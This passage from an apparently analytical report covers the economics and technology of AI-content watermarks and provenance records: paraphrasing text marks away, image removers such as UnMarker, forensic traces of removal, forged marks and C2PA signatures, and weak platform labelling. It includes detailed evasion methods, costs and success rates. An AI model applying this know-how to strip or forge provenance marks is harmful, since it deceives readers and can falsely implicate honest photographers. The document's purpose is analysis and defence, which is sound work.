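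The quality loss is harder to estimate. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, had a small open-weight model paraphrase marked texts and kept only the versions that scored close to the original on a similarity test. Paraphrasing removed the mark left by an open-source version of SynthID in 58 of 59 cases, with a median similarity of 0.83 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. This result is not decisive, because the texts were only 50 tokens long and the detector had recognized just six of the 30 marked texts before paraphrasing. The 59 cases are different rewrites of those six texts. In the worked example, even an unedited 50-token text would lie only 2.1 standard deviations above chance.

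Many rewrites also failed the similarity test. About half of the SynthID rewrites passed by one of Tamim and Khan's counts, and fewer than a quarter passed by another. At those rates, an evader would need two to four attempts per article, which would raise the cost from 1.3 cents to between 2.5 and 6 cents.

Longer texts keep more of the signal. But when *SAMark* (2026) paraphrased whole paragraphs, detection of SynthID on the strictest of its three measures fell from 99% to 44% with one paraphraser and to 25% with the other. Stronger models do more damage. *VOW* (2026) found that none of the several watermarks it compared remained reliably detectable after a paraphrase by GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, although most of the meaning survived. Replacing individual words with synonyms did much less damage to the watermarks.

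Other researchers found that paraphrasing damages the text. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) reports that paraphrasing often gave poor results in preliminary tests, especially for translations, where few wordings are correct. The findings probably disagree partly because the paraphrasing models differ, and a strong model can keep a text readable more easily. The measures differ too. A similarity score can stay high when a rewrite turns "must" into "may" or makes a lively opening dull. The first change could ruin a contract and the second could drive readers away from a travel article, but a student might not care about either.

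Designers can also make rewriting less effective by tying the mark to the meaning of a passage rather than its exact words. *SAMark*'s own scheme does this, and its detection rate stayed at or above 77% under the same two paraphrasers. An evader would then have to change what the text says, which is likely to take more work than changing its wording.

### Testing many articles together

A website that receives thousands of articles from one contributor can test them for a watermark together. If rewriting leaves 30% of the signal, a single 1,000-word article scores 3.3 standard deviations above chance, and ten such articles combined into one long text score more than 10 standard deviations above chance.

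The contributor's 10,000 travel articles contain about 13 million tokens, enough for a detector in principle to find the mark even if rewriting had removed 99% of the signal. In practice, this would work only if ordinary text averaged almost exactly 0.50. If common phrases raised that average to 0.501, the detector would flag an honest prolific writer as an evader. A website would also need to know that the articles came from the same person and mostly from the same model.

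Partially removing a watermark protects a student with one essay better than a content farm with one large account. The farm can spread its articles over many accounts, but it has to pay for them. It can also try to rewrite the articles thoroughly enough to leave no measurable signal, but that risks a larger loss of quality.

### Who bothers to remove the mark

Goedecke argues that text watermarks will always be trivial to remove. Even a fairly weak model without a watermark can paraphrase the text, and a person can do it by hand. Like EFF, Goedecke expects evaders to check their edits with a public detector. Since the mark consists only of word choices, Goedecke sees no way to protect it from someone who changes them.

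*Understanding Anthropic's AI Watermark* (2026), from the Brazilian programming blog AkitaOnRails, accepts that the mark is weak against anyone determined to erase it, but says it still works as a label because most people will never bother. This is compatible with Goedecke's description of what happens when somebody tries to erase the mark, since AkitaOnRails is guessing how many people will try.

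There is little evidence on what share of Claude's users remove the mark. Stanciuc reports that American searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60% in a week, but doesn't give the starting number. The 14,000 GitHub stars came from developers who marked a project as interesting but may not have run it. Another developer, Ansh Aneja, said that a removal tool had gained 8,500 users in a day, but Business Insider couldn't verify the figure. Some users cancelled their subscriptions instead of removing the mark.

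Even a good count from 2026 would be a poor guide to later years. As long as hardly any teachers, editors or websites can test for the mark, leaving it in place carries little risk, and people have little reason to spend even a cent on removing it. Demand for removal should rise once people start to lose money or grades over a positive test. AkitaOnRails may be right about people who use Claude for e-mails but wrong about students whose university has just received a detector.

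Goedecke's argument is also weaker while access to the detectors is restricted. Paraphrasing with another model is still easy, but an evader who can't test the result for Claude's watermark doesn't know whether the paraphrase removed it.

### Why an open detector helps evaders

An evader without a detector has to guess when they have rewritten enough to remove the watermark. They may stop too early and leave it in place, or continue after it is gone and damage the text unnecessarily.

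Suppose each round of rewriting removes the watermark from 60% of the articles that still carry it and reduces an article's remaining value by 5%. Suppose also that an article that still carries the mark when published earns nothing. With a detector, the evader can stop rewriting each article once it tests clean, which takes 1.7 rounds on average and preserves about 92% of the original value. Without a detector, the evader has to choose the number of rounds in advance. The best choice is three, which preserves about 80% of the value because most articles are rewritten more than necessary and 6% still carry the mark.

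If an article pays 50 cents and each rewrite costs 1.3 cents, evasion yields about 44 cents for a contributor with access to the detector and 36 cents for one without it. A contributor who could earn 40 cents from a labelled article would therefore evade only with access to the detector.

A public detector also helps the people who write removal tools. Konrad Kollnig, a law and technology researcher at Maastricht University, told Business Insider that anyone can use one to develop a remover, which he considers a major problem with all such watermarks. Customers of these tools can also use the detector to check which ones work. While the detector is private, a useless remover can sell as well as a good one, and buyers have reason to distrust both.

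However, keeping the detector private makes it less likely that anyone will catch an evader. Suppose the detector recognizes 95% of marked articles, but only one website in ten can use it. A contributor who leaves the mark in and picks websites without knowing which ones can test for it then has a 9.5% chance of being caught. In the travel example, evasion is profitable as long as that chance is below about 30%, even after the cost of removal, so this contributor has no reason to accept a label or remove the mark. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) raises the same difficulty in its title. Providers have marked a great deal of text that most readers cannot check.

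The provider can choose something between a secret detector and an unlimited public one. OpenAI's text detector reports only whether it finds a mark, which gives an evader less information than a score that falls with each edit. Providers can also limit the number of tests per account, as with image marks. A website could run the test itself and tell contributors the result only when it pays them at the end of the month. Evaders would still learn whether their rewriting had worked, but they would have to wait until then and risk losing the account.

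### What honest users pay

People with nothing to hide have no reason to rewrite their text, but they still use a model whose word choices carry a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues tested whether this makes the answers worse. They sent a random share of live Gemini requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, and analysed about 20 million responses. The share of positive ratings differed by 0.01 percentage points and the share of negative ratings by 0.02. Both differences favoured the watermarked model but were small enough to be chance. Raters who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side also found no significant difference.

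This is strong evidence that the watermark doesn't make the average chat worse, but weaker evidence about rare situations, such as how often a model refuses a dangerous request. A change there could go unnoticed among millions of ordinary ratings. Dathathri and colleagues also found that the version they tested somewhat reduces the variety among answers to the same question. Google can make the watermark stronger, but this lowers the quality of the text. The watermark has a negligible effect on speed, adding 0.57% to the time needed for each token on one test model.

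According to *Watermarks Without Verification*, the most prominent complaint about Claude's mark was that it would unavoidably make code worse. Anthropic replies that the software doesn't apply the mark where only one token is right, and that its internal tests found no effect on the content or readability of Claude's text. Code that has to be exact leaves few places to apply the mark, so it is hard to mark and fairly safe from damage.

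False suspicion is a more serious problem. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press offices' own drafts could end up with an AI mark even if the offices use Claude only to tidy, translate or format them. Anthropic expects light proofreading to leave too little signal to detect. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so someone who writes an article in Portuguese and has Claude translate it will get a fully marked English text, even though the ideas and facts are the author's own. Meyer similarly objects that the watermark "treats authorship as a binary thing". In 2024 OpenAI feared that its own watermark would unfairly affect people who use ChatGPT to improve their English.

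A detector can also flag text that no model wrote. Tamim and Khan's open-source version of SynthID flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%), including a standard typing-test sentence. Google's production system may do better, and longer texts should produce fewer of these errors. But if teachers or employers treat every positive result as proof of cheating, honest people who write with some help from a model will also have a reason to buy removal tools. A teacher who then found signs of removal could no longer assume the student had cheated.

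## Image watermarks, removal damage and forensic traces

A picture has much more room for a watermark than a page of text. A 512 × 512 colour image consists of 786,432 numbers, and a viewer won't notice if most of them change slightly. An evader can use the same freedom to try to remove the watermark. But removal tools tend to leave their own statistical pattern, which may still reveal the removal.

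### How SynthID marks a picture

SynthID's encoder, which adds the mark to a finished picture, and its decoder are both neural networks. The decoder gives any picture a score that should be high if the mark is present. Google trains the two networks together on pictures that have gone through random edits, such as crops, rotations and compression. If *f* is the encoder, *g* the decoder, *x* a picture and τ a random edit, Gowal and colleagues look for the networks that make

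E[ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1)]

as small as possible, subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε. The function ℓ penalizes the decoder's mistakes, on marked pictures in the first term and on unmarked ones in the second. The condition keeps the visible difference, *d*, between the original and the marked picture below a limit, ε. After training, the designers choose the score at which the detector reports a mark, so that it flags only a small share of unmarked pictures, such as one in a thousand.

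A larger limit ε on changes to the image allows a stronger watermark, which survives heavier editing but is easier to see. The same limit also restricts how much information the watermark can carry. A watermark that only identifies a picture as AI-made can use all of the permitted change for one signal, while one that also identifies the model or the customer has to divide it among many bits.

SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, carries 136 bits. Under the harshest combinations of edits in Google's tests, the decoder read about 89% of the bits correctly. A provider needs 27 bits to tell 100 million accounts apart. If each bit has a 90% chance of being read correctly and errors are independent, the decoder recovers the whole code only 6% of the time. But 136 bits can hold five copies of the code, and taking a majority vote on each bit raises the success rate to 79%.

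Flat-coloured logos and sparse drawings are harder to watermark than more detailed images because they have few places to hide a pattern. Gowal and colleagues suggest leaving nearly uniform images unmarked so that they don't constrain the watermark's design for other images.

When set to wrongly flag one unmarked picture in a thousand, the detector found SynthID-O's mark 99.98% of the time across 30 everyday edits at random strengths, and 99.72% of the time at the greatest strengths. The best of seven rival versions scored 90.62% and 83.37%. These are Google's own results, and they cover edits that ordinary users make by accident or for fun, not deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

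### Measuring damage to a picture

Researchers usually score damage with formulas, because asking people is slow. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values in two pictures, and converts it to decibels:

PSNR = 10 log<sub>10</sub>(255² / MSE).

Pixel values run from 0 to 255. A PSNR of 40 corresponds to a typical change of 2.6 steps per value, 30 to about 8 and 20 to about 26, so a higher PSNR means less damage. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches and equals 1 for identical pictures. LPIPS measures how much an image-recognition network's internal responses to the two pictures differ, and it equals 0 for identical pictures and rises with damage.

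Gowal and colleagues use such formulas cautiously and rely mainly on people. For each watermark they compared, they collected 10,000 ratings, half on marked pictures and half on unmarked ones, and checked how much more often raters found flaws in the marked ones. Two rival watermarks did well on the formulas but badly with the raters, because the formulas missed small but obvious flaws. An evader who relies on the formulas could miss such flaws too. A garbled shop sign could ruin the fake flood picture from the first section, yet it would hardly change an average over the whole image.

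### Stronger removal, worse pictures

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangle and Drop*, tested their own removal tool and several everyday edits on seven watermarks. The table gives averages for the six that carry a message. Random guessing would get half the bits wrong.

| Treatment | Message bits wrong | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 9% | 29.5 | 0.88 |
| Noise | 27% | 21.0 | 0.49 |
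| Rotation | 34% | 9.9 | 0.22 |
| Li and colleagues' tool | 40% | 29.0 | 0.90 |

Blur does little damage to the picture or the message, and noise damages both more. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern when they increased the strength of their own tool. Removal scores rose, but partly because the picture was deteriorating. At the fixed setting in the table, the tool did better than any of the edits, so a well-designed remover can remove much more of the message for the same loss of quality.

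Rotation has by far the worst quality scores, partly because both formulas compare pixels at the same position and rotation moves nearly all of them. Someone who needs a convincing photograph may not mind a slight tilt, so the formulas give poor estimates of *q*, the share of the picture's value that the evader loses.

The tool also leaves some of the message behind. If 40 of 100 bits are wrong, the 60 correct bits are two standard deviations above chance, which is weak evidence about a single picture. Ten pictures from one account that carried the same message and kept as much of it would together be more than six standard deviations above chance.

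### How little skill removal takes

Removing a watermark once required an expert, or at least software written for the purpose. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) consider a casual attacker, an average internet user with freely available software and no access to the watermark's detector or secret key. Their attacks cut the share of message bits that the decoder read correctly by 25% to 48%, depending on the watermark. Some of these watermarks can correct errors, but typically only while at least 90% of the bits are right, so even a 25% cut makes the message unreadable. The attacks damaged the images less than half as much as the strongest removers in a standard benchmark had.

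Two of the eight watermarks held up better, with detection staying above 50% whatever the attacker used. SynthID was not among the eight. The attack works best when the attacker knows which watermark a picture carries. Bulychev and colleagues trained a program that identifies the watermark correctly in 88–95% of cases, but an average internet user would need somebody else to build and share such a program. Once one capable person has done so, each user needs little effort to set up the attack, much as with a cracked game.

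In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose image models, used without adaptation, removed several kinds of hidden protection, including watermarks, so evaders may not need special software. These models did better than specialized tools in all four comparisons, and larger, more advanced models removed more. The researchers also tried and failed to design protections that would withstand the attack. The most promising design was a watermark that hides its signal in gradual changes across the picture rather than in fine detail, but an ordinary edit too small for most viewers to notice destroyed the version they tested.

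### UnMarker

The best-known removal tool, UnMarker, came from the University of Waterloo in Canada. Kassis and Hengartner argue in *UnMarker* that any robust watermark has to be in an image's frequencies, the rates at which brightness and colour vary from place to place, which are high in fine texture and low in broad shading. They reason that a watermark tied to particular pixels would not survive cropping, and that one that depended on a picture's content would not work on every picture. If they are right, a tool can attack the frequencies without knowing the watermark. UnMarker needs no access to the detector and no examples of unmarked pictures.

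Kassis and Hengartner tested UnMarker on seven watermarks. The hardest to remove were two that change an image's broad structure, and after UnMarker the better of these was detected 43% of the time. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that UnMarker also works on SynthID and succeeds more than 50% of the time across different AI models. For SynthID alone, United Nations University reports that detection fell from 100% to around 21%.

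Other researchers' results are less consistent. *MarkCleaner* (2026) compared 14 removal methods after adjusting them to do similar amounts of damage. UnMarker left an average detection rate of 46.6% across 12 watermarks, with detection falling below 10% for six and staying above 97% for five. StegaStamp, one of the two structural watermarks that Kassis and Hengartner had defeated, was still detectable 99% of the time. Kassis and Hengartner had combined UnMarker with light cropping, and differences in settings like this may explain much of the gap. *MarkCleaner* also introduces a competing tool, so its designers had no particular reason to find UnMarker's best settings.

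A watermark detector that misses most marked pictures can still be useful if it rarely flags unmarked ones. Kassis and Hengartner call a watermark with a 43% detection rate useless, and United Nations University compares any rate below 50% to random chance, but a coin toss would also flag half of the unmarked pictures. Suppose a detector flags 21% of the pictures that UnMarker has processed and one genuine photograph in a thousand. A processed picture is then 210 times as likely to be flagged as a genuine one. If the results are independent, an evader who publishes ten processed pictures has only about a 9% chance that all ten escape.

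UnMarker is also slow. *DeMark* (2026) puts its running time at up to five minutes per image and calls the loss of quality noticeable. *Hide&Seek* (2026) found UnMarker the slowest of five removers because it has to work out the changes for each picture separately. The Waterloo researchers ran it on a data-centre graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. If such a processor rents for $1.50 an hour, five minutes cost 12.5 cents. Someone with one fake flood picture can easily afford that, but a content farm whose pictures earn five cents each would lose money. A propaganda office with a million pictures would pay $125,000 and need 9.5 years of processor time, which it could spread over many machines. Faster tools already exist, so these figures are an upper limit. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) proposes a watermark intended to withstand UnMarker.

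### Removal, fidelity and stealth in the same picture

Researchers have usually called removal successful if the detector no longer finds the watermark and the picture still looks good. Goonatilake and Ateniese argue that an evader also needs the picture to pass as an ordinary one. They examined six removers, including UnMarker and the random-walk attack from the impossibility proof. For each, they trained a separate neural network to distinguish its outputs from clean pictures.

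For three of the removers, they started with about 158,000 photographs, artworks and generated images. They ran half of the images through the remover, then applied everyday edits to a sample from each half so that the network could not succeed just by recognizing compression or cropping. They used smaller collections for the other three removers because those were slow, worked only on certain images or had no public code.

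Goonatilake and Ateniese tested a detector for each of six watermark removers, setting each detector to flag about 1% of clean pictures. Each caught at least 99% of its remover's outputs. A single detector trained on all six removers caught 97.6%. One remover left a clear trace even though it erased the watermark from only two of 186 pictures. The detectors were not relying on details of the files. When the researchers saved every picture in the same uncompressed format, the UnMarker detector did just as well, while a test based on file size alone fell to chance.

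Goonatilake and Ateniese also tested how often a single output meets all of an evader's goals, which these percentages don't show. They ran 150 marked pictures through each of the five removers they could operate themselves. An output passed if the watermark detector missed the mark, the LPIPS distance from the marked picture was at most 0.35, and the forensic detector found no trace.

| Remover | Mark gone | Close to original | No trace found | All three |
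|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| CtrlRegen+ | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| WatermarkAttacker | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| NFPA | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walk | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

Only one output in 750 passed all three tests. By the usual two, UnMarker had a perfect record.

Multiplying the separate success rates would not give the true rate of complete success. In another experiment, Goonatilake and Ateniese tried to build a stealthier remover and ran it on 30 pictures. All 30 outputs stayed close to the original, 26 lost the watermark and four escaped the forensic detector. Multiplication gives 30/30 × 26/30 × 4/30 = 11.6%, or three or four complete successes. There were none, because the four that escaped the detector were the four that had kept their watermark. Lighter editing may leave no forensic trace because it also leaves the watermark in place. Multiplication can also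 underestimate success. If half of all pictures pass all three tests and the rest fail all three, the true success rate is 50%, but multiplication gives 12.5%.

A trace makes evasion more expensive only if somebody looks for it. Suppose the propaganda office from the earlier table publishes pictures instead of text, with the same values and costs. Evasion earned it 71 cents per item when the platform caught one in five. If the platform also tests for traces and catches 97.6%, evasion earns about one cent, less than the 56 cents the office can earn from its alternative. Catching about 37% would be enough to make the alternative more profitable.

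### What a trace can and cannot prove

A platform that scans every picture would falsely accuse many honest people. Suppose a million pictures arrive in a day and 1,000 of them have been processed by a watermark remover. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector trained on all six removers flags 976 of those and 9,990 unprocessed pictures, so about one flag in eleven is correct. At a stricter 0.1% rate, the detector catches 82% of processed pictures, and 45% of its flags are correct.

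Even a correct flag doesn't establish deceit. Someone may have used a noise-reduction tool that works much like a remover, or passed on a picture that someone else had processed. Goonatilake and Ateniese ran lighter, harmless versions of the same kinds of processing and got false alarms on 0.4% to 4% of the results. They also point out that a common edit is enough to erase one type of watermark. Where honest users routinely make that edit, its trace doesn't show why somebody made it.

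The detectors had also been trained on outputs from the removers they were meant to detect. An evader with a private tool might leave a trace that no detector recognizes. Recompression, which is common when people share pictures, also weakens known traces. It reduced the share of UnMarker outputs caught to 70% at the 1% setting, though a defender could train a detector on recompressed pictures. The watermark in these experiments was a research scheme, so the removal rates may not apply to SynthID.

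Attackers can adapt to a particular detector. Goonatilake and Ateniese adjusted a watermark remover's outputs to fool a fixed forensic detector and succeeded 99.97% of the time, but a newly trained detector then separated those outputs from clean images perfectly. Defenders who keep retraining their detector and restrict who can query the current version therefore have an advantage they would lose by relying on a single published detector.

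This advantage may not last, because Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that removal without a trace is possible in principle. They divide a picture into content that the remover must keep and fine detail that it may replace. Suppose a remover, without knowing the secret key or changing the picture too much, can replace the marked detail with detail drawn exactly as it would occur in clean pictures with the same content. Its outputs then have the same distribution as clean pictures, so any detector will flag them only as often as it flags clean pictures. Nobody knows how to build such a remover for real image generators. But better generators should come closer to the right distribution of detail, so the proof gives defenders little reason to rely on traces in the long run.

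In *RemTraceNet*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask how quickly a defender could respond to a new removal tool. They used only 100 processed pictures to train for each kind of processing, whereas Goonatilake and Ateniese used about 79,000 for each of their larger detectors. The *RemTraceNet* detectors caught 83–88% of processed pictures at a 1% false-positive rate, averaged over 23 kinds of processing and ten watermarks. For watermarks absent from the training pictures, the detection rate was up to eight percentage points lower. A defender who obtains a copy of a new remover can make the 100 training pictures without waiting for evaders to publish any. With a tool as slow as UnMarker, this would take just over eight hours and cost $12.50 at the rental price assumed above.

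The two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Yang and colleagues had only 100 unmarked or untouched pictures in each comparison, so a 1% false-positive rate means a single picture, and they chose the cut-off using the test pictures themselves. Twelve of their 23 kinds of processing are ordinary edits that may not remove a watermark, so a positive result for one of these could just mean that someone had made a routine adjustment to a photograph. They also didn't test the compression that platforms apply to uploads, which is the most common innocent explanation an investigator would have to rule out.

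### Forged marks and the people they accuse

Forgery harms people other than the forger. If a forger adds an AI mark to a genuine photograph, the photographer may lose a sale or a reputation, and the people whose suffering it documents may lose their evidence. The evader's formula doesn't include these losses. Making a provider's mark harder to remove doesn't reduce them and can make them worse, because a forged mark that survives cropping and compression will stay with the photograph as it spreads.

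*Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (Zhu, Wang and Gao, 2026) studied watermarks that an image generator adds while making a picture. For several existing schemes, a forger needed only one marked picture to copy from, and the detector then told the forgeries from unmarked pictures almost perfectly, as if the marks were genuine. These schemes use the same pattern every time, so a copied mark works on any picture. Zhu and colleagues instead vary the pattern with the subject, so a mark copied from a picture of a dog should fail on a photograph of a flood. Their scheme resisted forgery and removal better than the older ones, although an attacker who knew how it worked might do better than those in their tests.

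SynthID also ties its pattern to the picture. In 2026 a developer known as Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered the system and published code meant to strip its marks and insert them into ordinary photographs. Google disputes the claim, according to AI Productivity's *Google Disputes Claim That Its SynthID AI Watermark Was Reverse-Engineered*. Whether or not the code works, someone could cite the dispute to cast doubt on a positive SynthID result.

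Bulychev and colleagues' attack creates a different kind of false evidence by leaving the attacker's own mark in the picture, usually much easier to read than what remains of the original mark. The attacker can then claim to have made the picture, and the real creator has to find other proof.

Gowal and colleagues suggest that the provider confirm the mark on a suspicious picture only if the picture also matches one of the provider's stored fingerprints. A genuine photograph with a forged mark would normally have no match. But the provider could no longer confirm marks on pictures whose records it had deleted. Without this check, the accused photographer's best defence is an earlier copy of the file or other photographs of the same scene.

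### Audio and video

There is much less evidence on audio and video. SynthID watermarks audio by converting the sound wave into a spectrogram, an image of how its frequencies change over time, adding the mark to that image and converting it back into sound. Google DeepMind, which developed SynthID, says that listeners can't hear the mark and that it survives added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. These are the developer's claims about ordinary editing, and they don't show how hard it would be to remove the mark deliberately.

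SynthID marks every frame of a video, according to Google DeepMind (2024). Gowal and colleagues describe the research literature on video watermarking as sparse, and suggest that this may be because image methods carry over. Removing the watermark may cost more for video than for a single image. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames, so a removal tool that took five minutes per frame would need 20 hours and cost $30 at the same assumed rent. The tool would also have to treat neighbouring frames alike to avoid flicker, and a detector could combine the faint signals left in all of them. But a remover designed for video could process many frames together and cost far less, so $30 is a rough upper estimate.

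## Signed metadata, platform labels and what a missing label means

A screenshot copies a picture without its signed metadata, because the metadata is stored alongside the picture in the file. Removing a hidden watermark, by contrast, may damage the picture. Adding false metadata that passes inspection is much harder than taking a screenshot, but few evaders need to do it, because hardly any pictures carry signed metadata and most people accept pictures without it.

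### How a C2PA record works

C2PA, short for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, has more than 300 members. C2PA (2025) calls each record a manifest. Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. The process then runs as follows:

1. The camera writes assertions, which are statements about the picture. One must describe what happened to it, such as "created" or "edited". Another must contain a hash of the file, so that a later change to the picture will show.
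2. The camera gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it with a secret key. A certificate from an approved authority shows whose key it is.
3. An independent service can add a signed time-stamp. If the camera is offline, someone can add one later, provided the certificate hasn't expired.
4. If the photographer crops the picture, the editing program writes a new manifest, lists the original as an ingredient and signs with its own key.

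The newspaper's picture editor opens the file in a validator, a program that reads manifests. The validator confirms that nobody has altered the claim since it was signed, checks that the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list, and hashes the file again to see whether the result matches the hash in the manifest. It may also check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.

If everything matches, the editor knows that the holder of a recognized key signed these statements about this file, but the statements may still be false. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that an AI-made picture can carry a valid manifest naming a human author. C2PA also says that its records don't establish truth, and its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the identity of the signer. So the editor still has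 to decide whether to trust the camera's maker and the photographer.

A failed match is much harder to interpret than a successful one. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) assesses dozens of combinations of test results. It rates confidence as high when a valid manifest matches the file, even if no watermark is detectable. When the hash doesn't match, it gives several combinations the lowest rating, because an innocent change of format breaks the match just as a deceptive edit does.

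### How records disappear

Most uploads also strip the record, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), so the evader often doesn't need to take a screenshot. In a Washington Post test recorded in the AI Incident Database, reporters uploaded an AI video to eight large social platforms. All eight removed the video's signed record, and only YouTube added a warning, which it put in the description.

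Platforms have a financial reason not to keep the records. Goedecke notes that a manifest adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file. At 100 kilobytes each, manifests for a billion pictures would take up 100 terabytes of storage, and the platform would have to send the manifest with every download.

Few news images carry a provenance manifest. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a running count by a news industry standards body, had found manifests on 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) from news sites by July 2026. Thirteen were valid, one no longer matched its file and one had an expired certificate. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, more than anyone else, and no camera maker had signed any. A picture editor who rejected every image without a manifest would reject almost every genuine news photograph.

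C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online store. A hidden watermark in the picture carries an identifier that leads to the copy, and if the watermark is missing, software can search for a picture with a similar fingerprint. C2PA recommends that a person review fingerprint matches, because they are only approximate. The stored copy makes evasion harder only on platforms that search for it. There, an evader has to defeat the watermark and the fingerprint as well as strip the file's metadata.

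### Nikon's signed pug

Someone without the signing key can forge a record by stealing a key or by getting a trusted device to sign a false picture. In September 2025 Adam Horshack, a user of the photography forum DPReview, got a Nikon Z6 III to sign one. The camera's multiple-exposure mode would sign a combined picture even if part of it came from elsewhere. Horshack didn't have to break any cryptography, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*.

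Horshack then obtained a valid signature for an entirely AI-made picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). This took a suitable camera and unusual knowledge of Nikon's file format, but an evader needs to acquire each only once. A $2,500 camera used to sign 1,000 fakes would add $2.50 to the cost of each, or less if the evader later sold the camera.

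Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates. According to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, the company said the credentials on pictures already signed no longer proved the pictures' origin. The revocation therefore invalidated the credentials of honest photographers as well as those of any forgers.

The revocation also failed to stop some validators from accepting the forgery. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026). More than six months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature on a forged picture as valid, while Verifieddit's reported it as invalid. Neither reported the revocation. C2PA makes checking for revocation optional to protect privacy, since querying the issuer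 about a certificate can reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that validators could download lists of revoked certificates, which would reveal less, but the standard forbids this.

Some changes don't require a forged signature. C2PA lets a camera leave parts of a file outside the protected area so that a photographer can, for example, delete the location later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the location outside the protected area. When Golaszewski and colleagues changed it, a validator displayed the false location without a warning. Someone could use the same weakness to make a genuine flood photograph appear to come from another town. The researchers also found that an attacker could replace the time-stamp unnoticed.

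C2PA runs a programme to certify products that follow its standard, and says the programme gives the public confidence in their security. Golaszewski and colleagues object that certification relies largely on companies' own reports and involves no inspection of their code. Google and C2PA have since adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, but the researchers still advise against relying on C2PA records in journalism or court. Their examples show that forgery is possible, but not that it is common. An evader who can easily strip a record has little reason to forge one unless the audience expects a signature.

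### What platforms check

Platforms often fail to label AI pictures that nobody has tried to disguise. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026, a reporter posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

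Most of the platforms had improved since Indicator's earlier audit in October 2025, which found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI correctly in the second audit. Labelling can work well when both the AI company and the platform apply the standard and people don't alter their files. Meta, by contrast, didn't seem to attach C2PA records to pictures from its own AI tool.

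People who do alter their files can buy tools for it cheaply. China requires AI companies to put a hidden label in each file's metadata, and requires platforms to look for it. *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险* (尹, 2026) reports that an investigation by the Chinese newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily found dozens of removal tools on second-hand marketplaces, mostly priced between 1 and 10 yuan (roughly 14 cents to $1.40). An app with similar functions cost 19.8 yuan a month (just under $3).

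Its reporters generated pictures of handmade jewellery, bought two of the tools and subscribed to the app. They then opened accounts on several platforms for an invented jewellery brand. Every platform labelled the original pictures as AI-generated within ten minutes, but none labelled the processed versions. Even a picture that had carried a visible "AI-generated" mark went unlabelled after processing. The invented brand gained followers within days, and one person asked how to buy the earrings.

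The tools changed the metadata, and some also roughened the picture's texture to make it look more like a photograph. Zheng Jianpeng, technical director of a compliance company in Shenzhen, called this a crude attack that would leave a real hidden watermark intact. Other experts said platforms mostly screen the metadata when someone uploads a picture, because examining the pixels of every upload would take a lot of computing and slow the service down. An investigator might therefore still identify a processed picture later, but users would already have seen it without a label.

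Visible marks aren't much harder to remove. OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 launched on September 30, 2025, with a small moving logo on every video. Within days, half a dozen websites were offering to remove it, according to 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*. 404 Media tested three of them, and each removed the logo in seconds without obvious damage to the video. OpenAI also attached C2PA records and kept an internal search tool for tracing videos back to Sora. The tool still works after the logo is removed, but ordinary viewers can't use it.

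In August 2026 Google began letting users remove the visible mark from its AI content, while keeping the hidden SynthID mark (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). A missing visible mark is therefore no longer a sign that someone has tampered with a picture made by Google's AI.

An evader has to defeat only the checks that somebody runs. If the evader's picture carries a signed record, a visible mark and a hidden watermark, the cost of getting it past a platform depends on which of them the platform looks for:

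| Platform looks for | Evader's task | Cost per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Take a screenshot | Seconds of work |
| Signed record and visible mark | Use a removal service | Seconds, plus any fee |
| Signed record, visible mark and hidden watermark | Run a specialized remover | Perhaps 12.5 cents |

The last figure is the earlier estimate for UnMarker, which is more than the content farm earns from a five-cent picture. But on a platform that checks only metadata, the same farm can use the $3 app, which adds 0.03 cents per picture at 10,000 pictures a month. A stronger hidden watermark doesn't raise that cost, because the platform doesn't check for it. An evader who can choose among platforms will also prefer the one with the weakest checks, and other people may then share the picture on other platforms.

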